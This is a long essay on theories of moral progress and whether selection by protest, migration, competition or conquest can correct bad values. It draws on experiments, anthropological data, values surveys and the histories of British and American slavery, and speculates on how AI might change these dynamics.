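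Ethics can also acquire new functions. Rottschaefer (2012) accepts Kitcher's history and agrees that it shows progress, but describes how later functions, such as enhancing individual and social well-being, can conflict with the original one. A village that requires everyone to share every surplus may prevent quarrels but leave no one with the means to study or make art. Whether abandoning the rule would be progress depends on which function matters more, and a function does not matter more just because it came first.

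*The function of morality* (Smyth 2016) questions whether morality's original function is evidence of its present one. A polar bear's white fur serves as camouflage only because the Arctic is white. If someone moved polar bears to the Amazon and their descendants stayed white for a thousand generations, camouflage could not be the reason. Smyth concludes that one can infer a present function from a past one only if the conditions that made the trait useful still hold.

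Smyth thinks the conditions behind the evolutionary explanation of morality no longer hold. The usual account is about isolated groups of 50 to 150 people who dealt with one another face to face, often lacked food and faced predators, so a single cheat could endanger everyone. Modern Western societies are nothing like this. Kitcher replies that present hostilities mirror the ancestral ones, so the original function "remains primary". Smyth thinks that saying people still have to get along is too general, because it leaves out the conditions that explained morality in the first place. For example, gossip can restrain a cheat in a band of a hundred people who all know him, but it does little against the anonymous owner of a company abroad.

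Smyth's argument shows that morality's ancient history is weak evidence about what morality does now, but not that morality has lost its original function. Kitcher's supporters would need to study what moral rules do in modern societies. Smyth suspects that these rules reduce tension in some settings and worsen it in others. Railton's theory largely avoids the objection because it relies on conflicts of interest that can occur in any period.

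### Sauer's bias towards improvement

The fullest defence of the moral filter comes from Hanno Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*. He takes his slogan from Ralph Waldo Emerson: "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". Sauer does not think history has a final goal or that progress is guaranteed. He thinks that social change is biased towards moral improvement, and gives several mechanisms:

- **Growth.** A larger society has to find terms on which strangers will cooperate, so it tends to extend moral standing to more people.
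- **Diversity.** When people see others thrive under different customs, they stop treating their own harmless customs as duties.
- **Technology.** Washing machines and other appliances helped women to enter paid work, and better farming methods reduced the incentive to conquer land.
- **Knowledge.** Research discredits false beliefs about differences between groups.
- **Social movements.** Those that fail leave society much as it was, while those that succeed improve it.
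- **Imperfect learning.** Something gets lost each time a generation learns its norms, and norms that have no emotional appeal, power or practical benefit behind them are the most likely to go.

Institutions then preserve the gains. Sauer compares them to the Tukanoan method of preparing manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds, in the Colombian Amazon. The Tukanoans scrape, grate and wash the root, and leave part of it for two days before baking. The poison takes years to show its effects, so a cook couldn't easily discover what each step is for and has to copy the whole procedure. In Sauer's view, people likewise benefit from rules of cooperation they don't fully understand. Moral progress can therefore continue without each generation becoming kinder, but it depends on conformity and even gullibility.

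For Sauer, the feedback mechanism is cultural selection. People keep arrangements that serve their interests, and other groups copy the ones that succeed. But people who copy without understanding can preserve a cruel rule as faithfully as a useful one. Imperfect learning should remove rules that people have no incentive to follow, but fines provide an incentive, as Boyd and Richerson's model showed.

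To show a bias towards inclusion, the argument about social movements also needs the premise that movements for inclusion succeed more often than movements demanding that a group lose its rights. The fact that successful movements leave a mark does not establish this. Suppose that in each generation 10 per cent of excluded groups gain equal standing and 5 per cent of included groups lose it. The share of groups with equal standing then settles at two thirds. If both rates are 10 per cent, it settles at half. Sauer also relies on evidence that health, wealth, safety and political participation have improved.

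Morality got worse during much of earlier history. Sauer discusses the historian Ian Morris's argument that foragers tend to value equality, farmers hierarchy, and users of fossil fuels equality again. Sauer calls the 10,000 years after farming began a self-inflicted nightmare. Farming was a new technology and allowed societies to grow, so two mechanisms supposed to improve morality accompanied a long decline.

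Sauer says that without a bias towards improvement, history would look like a more or less patternless drift. Another possibility is that the bias depends on how an economy works. History would then contain long trends both towards and away from improvement, and the recent trend would be a poor guide to what would happen in an economy run largely by AI.

### Inclusive morality as a product of safety

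Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that human moral psychology is flexible, and that whether people care about outsiders depends largely on the conditions they live in. People tend to limit their concern to their own group where strangers are likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food. They can extend it to outsiders when institutions keep them safe and well supplied, but may give up this more inclusive morality if conditions get worse.

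In Sauer's summary of the theory, moral concern contracts during economic turmoil and political instability, and also when demagogues falsely convince people that they face such dangers.

The feedback can run in either direction. Safety makes people more willing to cooperate with outsiders, and wider cooperation can make everyone richer and safer. But fear can reduce cooperation, which gives people more to fear.

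Buchanan and Powell's theory gives the moral filter less support than it may seem to. It implies that successful societies will often have better values, but because success improves values rather than the reverse. Rich countries could become more inclusive even if inclusion never helped any country compete. In that case, nothing would protect inclusive values if another kind of society became rich, or if people in a rich country became afraid.

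Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, doubts that security makes people liberal. He points out that aristocrats were the most secure members of their societies, and they oppressed everyone else. One possible reply is that equality threatened aristocrats in particular, since they lived on the work of people they excluded. If so, security encourages inclusion mainly among people who do not profit from exclusion.

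### Whether liberal values spread because they are true

Huemer himself argues that liberal values have spread because they are objectively correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

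Huemer argues that genetic change is far too slow to explain the shift in values, and that separate social explanations would make it a coincidence that the changes all led towards the same coherent outlook. If industry made slavery unprofitable, for example, something else must have promoted votes for women, and another cause must have turned people against torture. People gradually recognising a truth would explain why the changes fit together, much as it explains why astronomers in different countries agree. If Huemer is right, values improve largely through reasoning, and functional pressure need not play much part.

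In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Nathan Cofnas (2020) explains liberal reforms by a common cause that does not involve moral truth. Many people adopt liberal values because they stand to gain from them. As societies become richer, they also become better at suppressing violence, and people find it easier to empathise with others. This makes the shared direction of the reforms much less of a coincidence, since slaves, women without the vote and people at risk of torture all have similar reasons to want them. Cofnas argues that empathy does not lead people to objective moral truth either, because evolution can explain why we have it.

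Cofnas also thinks that a society's norms depend largely on the balance of power between its factions. Almost any system of norms is possible, but those that frustrate many people are less stable because they provoke resistance. This is close to Railton's mechanism, but Cofnas does not claim that its results are morally better.

Marcus Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies to Cofnas in defence of Huemer's argument. Such a reply is possible because self-interest is irrelevant to moral truth only on some views of what moral truth is. If an arrangement is right when it serves everyone's interests, as Railton believes, then more and more people insisting on their interests could lead a society towards it.

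The trend all these accounts try to explain may also depend on the choice of dates. In a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, one speaker observes that Western countries colonised for about five hundred years before decolonising over fifty. Someone applying Huemer's method in 1750 might have concluded that history tends towards colonialism.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that the trend would continue even if it is real. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they don't think present agreement is good evidence that most people with power will eventually hold the correct moral view and act on it. People with different values agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both want to cure diseases. But with much more advanced technology,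 the first might want to create lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might find worthless.

Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church regarded polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Outside pressure on a practice eventually changed what people valued, and presumably it would have worked just as well for a worse cause.

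Past progress doesn't reassure MacAskill and Moorhouse much more. Modern people judge history by their own values, so they naturally see it as moving toward those values. The liberal trend may have been an accident of which countries industrialised first or won the major wars. It may have resulted from globalisation, which rewards countries for conforming. Or liberal societies may have done better economically under industrial and post-industrial conditions, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. There have also been losses, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

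MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss one way selection might favour better values. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow even if they persuade no one. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, and this growth may come too late if the most important decisions are made early.

Their standard is demanding because they ask whether humanity will achieve most of the possible good. Values could rule out slavery or torture without converging on anything so specific. The argument therefore weakens a modest claim like Railton's less than it weakens the hope that history leads to the best moral view. The point about causes applies to both, since we cannot expect a trend to outlast whatever produced it.

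### Those who cannot protest

If unrest is what improves norms, it can protect only those able to cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of chickens, which cannot strike or organise. People kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be even worse placed, because their designers could make them enjoy their servitude and never complain.

Railton recognised the problem for children and future generations. He answers that people can come to treat others' interests as part of their own, much as a young person saves for the older person she will become. This works well for children, because their parents will fight for them, but it gives less protection to people who will live in three hundred years, because nobody alive now will meet them.

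A small minority also depends on its allies. Deaf people could not disrupt most countries by going on strike, but nearly all have hearing relatives who may speak up for them. A minority whose members marry only each other and live apart has fewer such allies.

Many countries show concern for those who cannot protest by having laws that reduce the suffering of farm animals, although these laws raise costs and bring no material benefit to their supporters. Sauer expects such concern to grow, because people who have accepted that race and sex are morally arbitrary will come to think the same of species. So far, though, the number of animals in factory farms has risen enormously while concern for other people expanded. Sympathy has changed how some farms treat animals, but functional pressure adds little, because keeping hens in cages does not make a country weaker.

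### How AI could change the conditions

On Railton's and Joshua Cohen's theories, much depends on how hard it is to ignore a group. In the earlier example, the majority gained 100 from excluding a minority but gave up the exclusion because policing it would have cost 120. If AI surveillance reduced that cost to 40, the majority would keep the exclusion and gain 60 overall. The minority's strikes would also matter less if AI could do the strikers' work. But AI could also help members of a scattered group find each other, learn how others live and agree on demands, which would make exclusion harder to maintain.

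AI could also prevent discontent from arising. If AI companions taught people to be satisfied with an arrangement that was bad for them, those people would put no pressure on anyone to change it. Value drift of this kind would remove the feedback that might otherwise have corrected it.

In Kitcher's theory, people improve their ethics because altruism failures cause conflict. AI systems that monitored agreements and settled disputes might prevent this conflict even if people cared less about one another. Societies would then have less need for rules that remedy altruism failures, and those rules might survive mainly out of habit. One could apply Smyth's test by asking whether people would develop moral concern under these new conditions if they did not already have it.

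Sauer's mechanisms require people to recognise which arrangements serve their interests and to be able to adopt them. If AI systems chose and ran the institutions, people's interests would count only as far as those systems, or their owners, took them into account. AI could also make learning more accurate. A system that taught every generation exactly the same norms would preserve moral gains, but also norms that people might otherwise have let lapse. The result could be lock-in, where one set of values is so well protected that later change becomes very unlikely.

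Cofnas's theory implies that norms would change to fit any new balance of power, so liberal values would be at risk if most people lost the means to insist on them. Huemer's account leaves more room for hope, because AI could help people reason better about ethics. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people would want advice that overturned their values, and note that politicians already choose advisers who share their worldview.

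Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that moral concern would widen if AI made people safe and rich, and narrow if it made their lives insecure. Believing in a threat is enough to narrow moral concern, so persuasive AI could also have this effect on people who were in no danger.

The theories differ most about a country in which AI provides plenty for everyone and makes effective protest impossible. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests that its citizens would become more inclusive, because they would have little to fear from outsiders. Railton's theory suggests that a group whose interests were overlooked would have no way to make the others take notice.

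## Experiments and comparative data on how strongly and how fast selection acts

Protest, competition, a neighbour's example or any other corrective has to act on bad values before they change again. Selection that takes a thousand years can do little about a change that takes thirty. Researchers have studied the speed of selection in settings from laboratory games to boat designs developed over more than two thousand years, but seldom for moral values.

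### People leave groups that work badly

Selective migration is the easiest process to study in a laboratory, because the experimenter can let people move freely. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people play a game in seven groups of twelve for thirty rounds. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two institutions, one with sanctions and one without. In both, players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members of that institution. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In the institution with sanctions, players could spend them to reward or punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. A token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and a token spent on a punishment took away three.

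If all twelve players are in the institution without sanctions, each token a player contributes returns only 0.13 tokens to her, so she does best to contribute nothing. If everyone does this, each player ends the round with 40 tokens, compared with 52 if everyone contributes everything. Sanctions can push players towards the better outcome, but they use up tokens.

In the first round, only 37 per cent of players chose the sanctioning institution, and they earned 39 tokens on average while the others earned 44. After about five rounds, its members were earning more than the others. By the last round, 93 per cent of players had joined it, and they contributed 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51. The few who stayed outside contributed 3 and earned 42.

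In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at laboratories in seven European countries. In five countries, the results met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions still earned more on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and in Oxford only 64 per cent of players had chosen sanctions by the end.

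This is good evidence that people move towards institutions that pay them more, and can do so quickly. But the game removed nearly everything that slows migration in real life. Moving was free, nobody could turn newcomers away, and from the second round everyone saw the average earnings in both institutions. Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that the price of punishment was arbitrary, and that nobody knows how high it could go before sanctions stopped being profitable. They warn against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions, although they mention a similar experiment in Turkey that agreed with it. The warning seems right, because players in some of the societies that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied punished generous people.

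Sanctions became profitable only because enough people put up with lower earnings in the early rounds. If a norm's benefits took twenty years to appear, its followers would have to stay for much longer, and with free movement they might all leave before anyone found out that the norm worked. Migration can therefore filter out good norms as well as bad ones if people judge too early.

### Competition between firms and trust

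Firms also compete as groups, and they close far more often than countries do. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele reasoned that if competition between groups sustains cooperation, people who work in more competitive industries should be more cooperative. They used survey answers about whether most people can be trusted as a sign of cooperativeness.

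Their first evidence came from 614 American workers whom the General Social Survey interviewed in 2004. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made outside its fifty largest firms. For each additional 10 percentage points in this share, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say that people can usually be trusted. The share is 87 per cent for used-car dealers but about 1 per cent for firms that make chocolate from cacao beans. The estimate implies that workers at used-car dealers should be 16 points more likely to express this trust than otherwise similar workers at chocolate makers.

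Trusting people may prefer certain industries, so Francois and colleagues also looked at what happened when competition changed. From the 1970s on, American states began to admit banks from other states, each at a different date. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust stayed level for about three years after a state's reform, then rose by an estimated 1.6 points a year. The researchers also followed workers in Germany over five-year intervals. When workers changed industry, their trust tended to move in the same direction as the level of competition, by about 4.5 points for a 10-point difference in competition.

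In a game played in Paris, strangers were paired, and each could put up to 10 euros into a pot that grew by half before the two shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.75 euros for each euro she put in. Without competition, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell below 1. Other players competed, and a pair received its pot only if it was at least as large as another pair's. Their median contribution started just under 5 euros and was above 6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67 per cent of the players who had competed said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 per cent of those who had not.

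Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) reports that Oliver Scott Curry doubted that any of this had much to do with cultural group selection. Nearly every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when it pays more. The Paris game supports his point. If the other three players each contribute 10 euros, a player who does the same leaves with 15, while one who keeps her money leaves with 10, so competition has made contributing the selfish choice. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* gives the same explanation for the results of a similar experiment, in which competition aligned the interests of the individual and the group even though strangers met only once.

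No pair in Paris went out of business, so the game tested how people respond to incentives, not whether selection removes groups that cooperate badly. The study of bank reform comes closer to testing selection because many firms did close, but it does not show that those firms had less trusting workers. The German results may be more useful because they suggest that newcomers pick up the attitudes of the place they join, as the models of group selection require.

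In Paris, players who met generous rivals became more trusting, just as players with generous partners did, even though generous rivals cost them money. This result is encouraging for the moral filter because competition did not limit goodwill to a player's own side. But trust is a belief about how others behave, and people can come to expect better behavior from strangers without caring more about them. Other experiments have found that market incentives can crowd out moral concern. After reviewing both kinds of result, *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (2026) concludes that the effect of competition depends on the institutions around it.

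### How often clans died out in New Guinea

The slowest process is natural selection between groups. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated its speed from ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their finding that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out every 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, where war killed about 35 per cent of men, 18 per cent of clans died out per generation. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

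Soltis and colleagues calculated that, at such rates, a norm that helped groups survive could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. A simple example gives a similar answer. Suppose that clans with the norm never die out, that 16.7 per cent of the others (the median rate) die out in each generation, and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so the norm spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of clans in about 24 generations, or 600 years. This would take about 6,800 years at the lowest extinction rate, or about 1,150 years at the median rate if the norm only halved a clan's risk of dying out.

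These are calculations of what could happen. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, two of whom took part in the original study, acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which norms the winners held. The study measured how often clans died out, but it could not show that their norms were the cause. A clan might have lost because it was small or had fewer allies nearby.

Turchin raises the further problem that the clans that destroyed one another mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language, so they probably shared most of their norms. F_ST, the share of variation between groups in the earlier models, would therefore have been low. Norms must have differed more between peoples with separate languages, but these peoples rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. War thus selected mainly among groups with similar norms.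 Turchin attributes this to mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, one people after another spread over thousands of kilometres.

Researchers know more about the customs involved in the case of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich describe the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's work on bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. The Nuer's bridewealth customs led them to maintain larger tribes, so they could send more men into a fight. During the 19th and early 20th centuries they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many of the people they defeated. Selection here was several times faster than the estimate for New Guinea. But it favoured the Nuer's customs because they produced larger fighting forces, which is evidence for the performance filter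 and not for the moral one.

Competition between cultural groups may also have influenced whom people are willing to help. Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) reports that Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew found people more willing to cooperate with members of another group if its culture is similar to their own, as the theory predicts. But this might be because people find it easier to deal with anyone whose rules they already know, and the result doesn't show how long selection takes.

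### Canoe hulls and canoe decorations

It is easier to tell what makes a boat work than what makes a society work. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain observed that a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and the sea in effect determines which designs survive. A century later Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for this effect in canoes from Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. People from Fiji probably began settling Polynesia between 2,500 and 3,000 years ago, and the societies they founded developed in relative isolation.

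Rogers and Ehrlich used descriptions of traditional canoes to record the presence or absence of 134 features. They classed 96 as functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. For each pair of island groups, they took the features found in at least one group and calculated the distance as the share found in only one. If two groups had ten features between them and shared six, the distance was 0.4.

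The distances were smaller for functional features, so these had apparently changed more slowly. To check whether chance could explain the difference, Rogers and Ehrlich randomly reassigned the features to the two classes 10,000 times. Only 56 of these trials produced a difference as large as the real one. The two sets of distances were also unrelated, so how much the hulls of two island groups differed did not predict how much their decorations did.

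Drowning could explain why the functional features changed slowly, since models of long voyages suggest that as many as half of the travellers may have died. But Rogers and Ehrlich accept that builders may also have kept to designs they knew to be good. The decorations may have changed faster because people wanted to look different from their neighbours. The data cannot separate these explanations. All of them imply that practical consequences slowed change in the functional features, but being cautious about changing a design works only where people can tell which features matter.

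Some values probably help keep a society functioning, as a hull keeps a canoe afloat. A society in which nobody repays loans, feeds children or helps defend the village will be in trouble within a few years. Other values, such as concern for wild animals and respect for the wishes of the dead, seem to matter less to whether a society functions. Views about what consenting adults do in private may also belong in this group. The canoe data suggest that these values can change quickly while the rules that keep a society going stay much the same. A stable economy and a working legal system would then be poor evidence that the society's other values are safe from drift.

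A value can also move from one class to the other. Rogers and Ehrlich note that knowledge of canoe building is disappearing fast in Oceania now that people no longer need it to survive. If AI did the work for which people have relied on one another's honesty or courage, those virtues could likewise lose the practical need that sustains them.

In simulation, selection can even favour a social arrangement because it works badly for the people who live under it. Rogers (2010), in *Patterns and processes of cultural change*, describes a computer model of societies that divide their resources either equally or by class. The populations of equal societies settled at the number their land could support. In unequal societies, numbers rose and fell sharply, and shortages drove people out to settle elsewhere. This migration made unequal societies more common, and they spread even more where harvests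 varied from year to year.

### Conquest is rare and values have diverged

States once disappeared at about the same rate as clans in New Guinea. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal estimates in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. There were then about a third as many states as there are now, so around 13 per cent of them disappeared per generation. Since 1945 conquest has destroyed very few states, among them South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against taking other countries' territory. The rarity of conquest is some evidence for the economist Robin Hanson's argument that selection among modern cultures has weakened.

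Even before 1945, when conquest ended a state, its people's culture and values often survived. Poland disappeared in 1939 and returned after the war. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and when they regained independence in 1991, most of their people still spoke Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian.

Values have meanwhile changed a great deal. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed 40 questions that the World Values Survey put to more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation, grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution and 61 per cent on euthanasia.

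Different countries took part in different waves of the survey, which could have exaggerated the trend. Jackson and Medvedev therefore also looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, even as the world's regions have moved apart.

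The standard deviation between countries in attitudes to homosexuality rose by 141 per cent, which makes the variance between countries nearly six times as large. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, so F_ST for these attitudes has probably risen. Selection between countries could therefore act on them more strongly than it could in the 1980s, provided that they affect how well countries do.

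There is little sign that attitudes to homosexuality affect prosperity. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 (homosexuality is never justifiable) to 1 (it always is), the average answer rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. One pair of cases cannot rule out a small effect, but a large one would make it hard to explain why the two places did equally well.

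A broader set of values may affect prosperity. *Cultures and Persons* summarises research by the political scientist Christian Welzel on emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. These values rose in almost all the countries he studied, and fastest in knowledge economies. The rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 survey wave, according to data used in *Emancipating Sexuality*. Across 49 countries, Welzel found that growing wealth and more emancipative values each predicted the other. If the performance filter favoured freedom, one would expect emancipative values to predict growing wealth. But Welzel had to extrapolate values for years when some countries had no survey, and a third factor such as education could have raised both wealth and support for freedom.

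Some societies keep their customs much longer than others, possibly because copying one's parents works best when the world stays as the parents knew it. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this explanation in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They measured how much average temperatures varied from one twenty-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived in more stable climates care more about tradition today, and their customs have changed less. The pattern also holds among the descendants of immigrants, who no longer live in the ancestral climate.

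This is evidence that practical conditions influence values, but the influence has outlasted the conditions by generations. An attachment to tradition could slow the drift of values in these societies, but it could also slow their response if AI changed the economy so much that the old customs stopped working.

### Whether imitation and migration are fast enough

The table sets the speed of selection in these studies beside the recent change of opinion in Canada.

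| Process | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Free migration in a game (Gürerk and colleagues) | Players under sanctions rose from 37% to 93% | 30 rounds |
| More competition between firms (Francois and colleagues) | Trust began to rise | About 4 years after the reform |
| Extinction of clans (Soltis and colleagues) | A useful norm could reach most groups | 500 to 1,000 years |
| Change of opinion in Canada (Jackson and Medvedev) | Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 | 20 years |

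Group extinction is far too slow to control changes as fast as the Canadian one. Suppose a norm had to spread from 49 to 74 per cent of clans through the extinction of clans without it. At New Guinea's median extinction rate, this would take about 150 years, even if the norm gave complete protection. Canadians made the same shift in 20 years by changing their minds, without any group dying out. If AI led a country to adopt a cruel value in two decades, selection between countries would need centuries to undo the damage, assuming that countries died out as often as New Guinea's clans did.

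The remaining mechanisms, imitation and migration, can be quick once people know which group is doing better, but finding out may take much longer. If a change in values lowered a country's economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.9, after twenty years the country would be about 2 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. Nobody could separate that difference from the effects of wars, oil prices and elections. If growth fell to 1 per cent, the country would be about 18 per cent poorer, which people would notice, though they might blame the wrong cause. So imitation can filter values with large, early effects, but it is likely to miss values whose effects are small or delayed, however harmful they become in the long run.

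In a 2016 commentary, Carlos Santana and colleagues point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when people mix a new religion with their old one. Group selection may not explain why they adopt these traits and not others. A government can buy a rich country's machines and copy its banking laws without adopting its views on marriage or dissent. Imitation therefore selects only weakly among values that people can separate from whatever made the other country rich.

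Migration can favor societies that work well even when people do not know why they work, because people only need to prefer living there. But fewer than one person in twenty lives outside the country where they were born. Visas, language and family keep most people where they are, and those who move often go for wages. A rich country that mistreats a minority may still attract more people than it loses, as long as the newcomers do not expect to belong to that minority.

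The change in trust after the American bank reforms shows that attitudes can respond to competition within a few years, at least where firms constantly open and close. Countries are not replaced nearly as often, and many of their values give competitors no advantage to exploit. For those values, the studies contain no example of selection acting as fast as opinion changes.

AI could worsen the mismatch by spreading a value faster without speeding up its consequences. If an AI system persuaded a generation to stop wanting children, opinion might shift within five years, and school enrolment would soon fall. But the shortage of workers would take about twenty years to appear, and by then many of the people it had persuaded would be too old to have children.

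## Oppressive practices that lasted: slavery, human sacrifice, footbinding and genital cutting

Slavery, human sacrifice, footbinding and genital cutting all lasted for centuries, so even slow selection should have had time to act on them. A cruel custom may last because it strengthens the whole society, because it benefits the people who control it, or because any family that gave it up alone would be worse off. The way a custom ended is often the best evidence of which of these kept it going.

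### British slavery was profitable when Parliament turned against it

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known functional explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from Caribbean slavery helped to pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that slavery later became a burden. In his view, the sugar colonies suffered from worn-out soil, debt and inefficient labour after the American War of Independence, and survived only because Britain protected them from competitors. He claimed that Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833 because the colonies were producing too much sugar. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but did not think it was decisive.

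On this account, slavery ended because it had stopped working. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued instead that Parliament had destroyed a business at the height of its potential. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he used the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on, and found that trade with the British West Indies grew sharply between the early 1780s and 1800. The colonies' share of British overseas trade began a long decline only well after they had lost their supply of African labour. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put the peak share at 21 per cent, in 1803 to 1807. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising.

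Neither Drescher nor his supporters explained why so many people at the time thought the colonies were failing. Older islands such as Barbados may have given that impression. A false belief in decline could still have helped the abolitionists, since politicians act on the costs they expect. But Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited, and they estimate that Britain gave up a great deal.

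They calculate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Britain also lost about 5,000 lives, most of them to disease. Naval patrols, diplomacy and compensation for slaveowners made up only 0.14 percentage points of the 1.8 per cent. Most of the rest was lost business, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how trade would have developed without the ban. Britain clearly did lose business, though. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

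Economic competition favored slavery. David Eltis, whose book the same essay reviews, concluded that slavery reached its greatest economic importance after Britain and the United States had outlawed the overseas trade, because demand for sugar, coffee and cotton kept growing. Traders brought about 2.25 million Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860, mostly illegally, and planters in Cuba and Brazil took over markets that British planters could no longer supply.

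Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence largely by its domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters formed the core of the antislavery movement. They wanted to root out corruption in English society and saw the slave trade as part of it. Several times, a mainstream party needed their support and adopted their cause in return. Like everyone else, the Dissenters paid for the campaign through taxes and more expensive sugar. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study in which Gwee and Tan analyzed the parliamentary votes on whether to end the expensive patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them. Popular support was also unusually broad, and almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833.

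### Whom American slavery made richer

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slavery in the American South was highly profitable and growing stronger on the eve of the Civil War. They estimated that Southern slave agriculture produced 35 per cent more than Northern family farms from the same amount of land, labour and capital. They were disputing a once common view among economists that Southern slavery was inefficient and likely to collapse by itself.

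Critics disputed almost everything Fogel and Engerman claimed. One wrote in The New York Review of Books that their efficiency index was just a ratio of output to input for a single year, 1860, and couldn't support the conclusions they drew from it. Others disputed their explanation of why slaves had worked so hard. Fogel and Engerman stressed rewards, and calculated from one plantation's records that a field hand received 0.7 whippings a year on average. Herbert Gutman showed from the same records that someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days, which all the other slaves could see.

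The finding about productivity has held up better than the explanation for it. In a review essay on *Time on the Cross*, Weiss reports a 1995 survey in which nearly all the economic historians agreed that slavery had been profitable and viable. Only 28 per cent of those in economics departments and 35 per cent of those in history departments rejected the claim that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free labour.

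Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, point out that earlier calculations of slavery's efficiency counted what slaveholders paid for labour but left out what it cost the people who did the work. In their main example, an enslaved person produced goods worth about $60 a year and received $30 of this as food, clothing and shelter. They estimate that living and working in slavery cost that person $420, so the slaveholder gained $30 by imposing a cost fourteen times as large. They derive the $420 from the amounts people accept for running a risk of death, and it could be much too high or too low. Even their lowest estimate, which counts only the extra pay that freed people demanded for working in gangs, values emancipation at about 4 per cent of the country's annual output, and their highest values it at 35 per cent.

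This gain need not have made the country any stronger. In Hornbeck and Logan's example, output falls from $60 to $40 a person after emancipation, because free people choose to work less hard. An army or a tax collector could use the extra $20 produced under slavery, but would gain nothing from the freed people's relief. So an institution can be enormously wasteful, once the welfare of the people it harms is counted, and still not put its society at a disadvantage against rivals.

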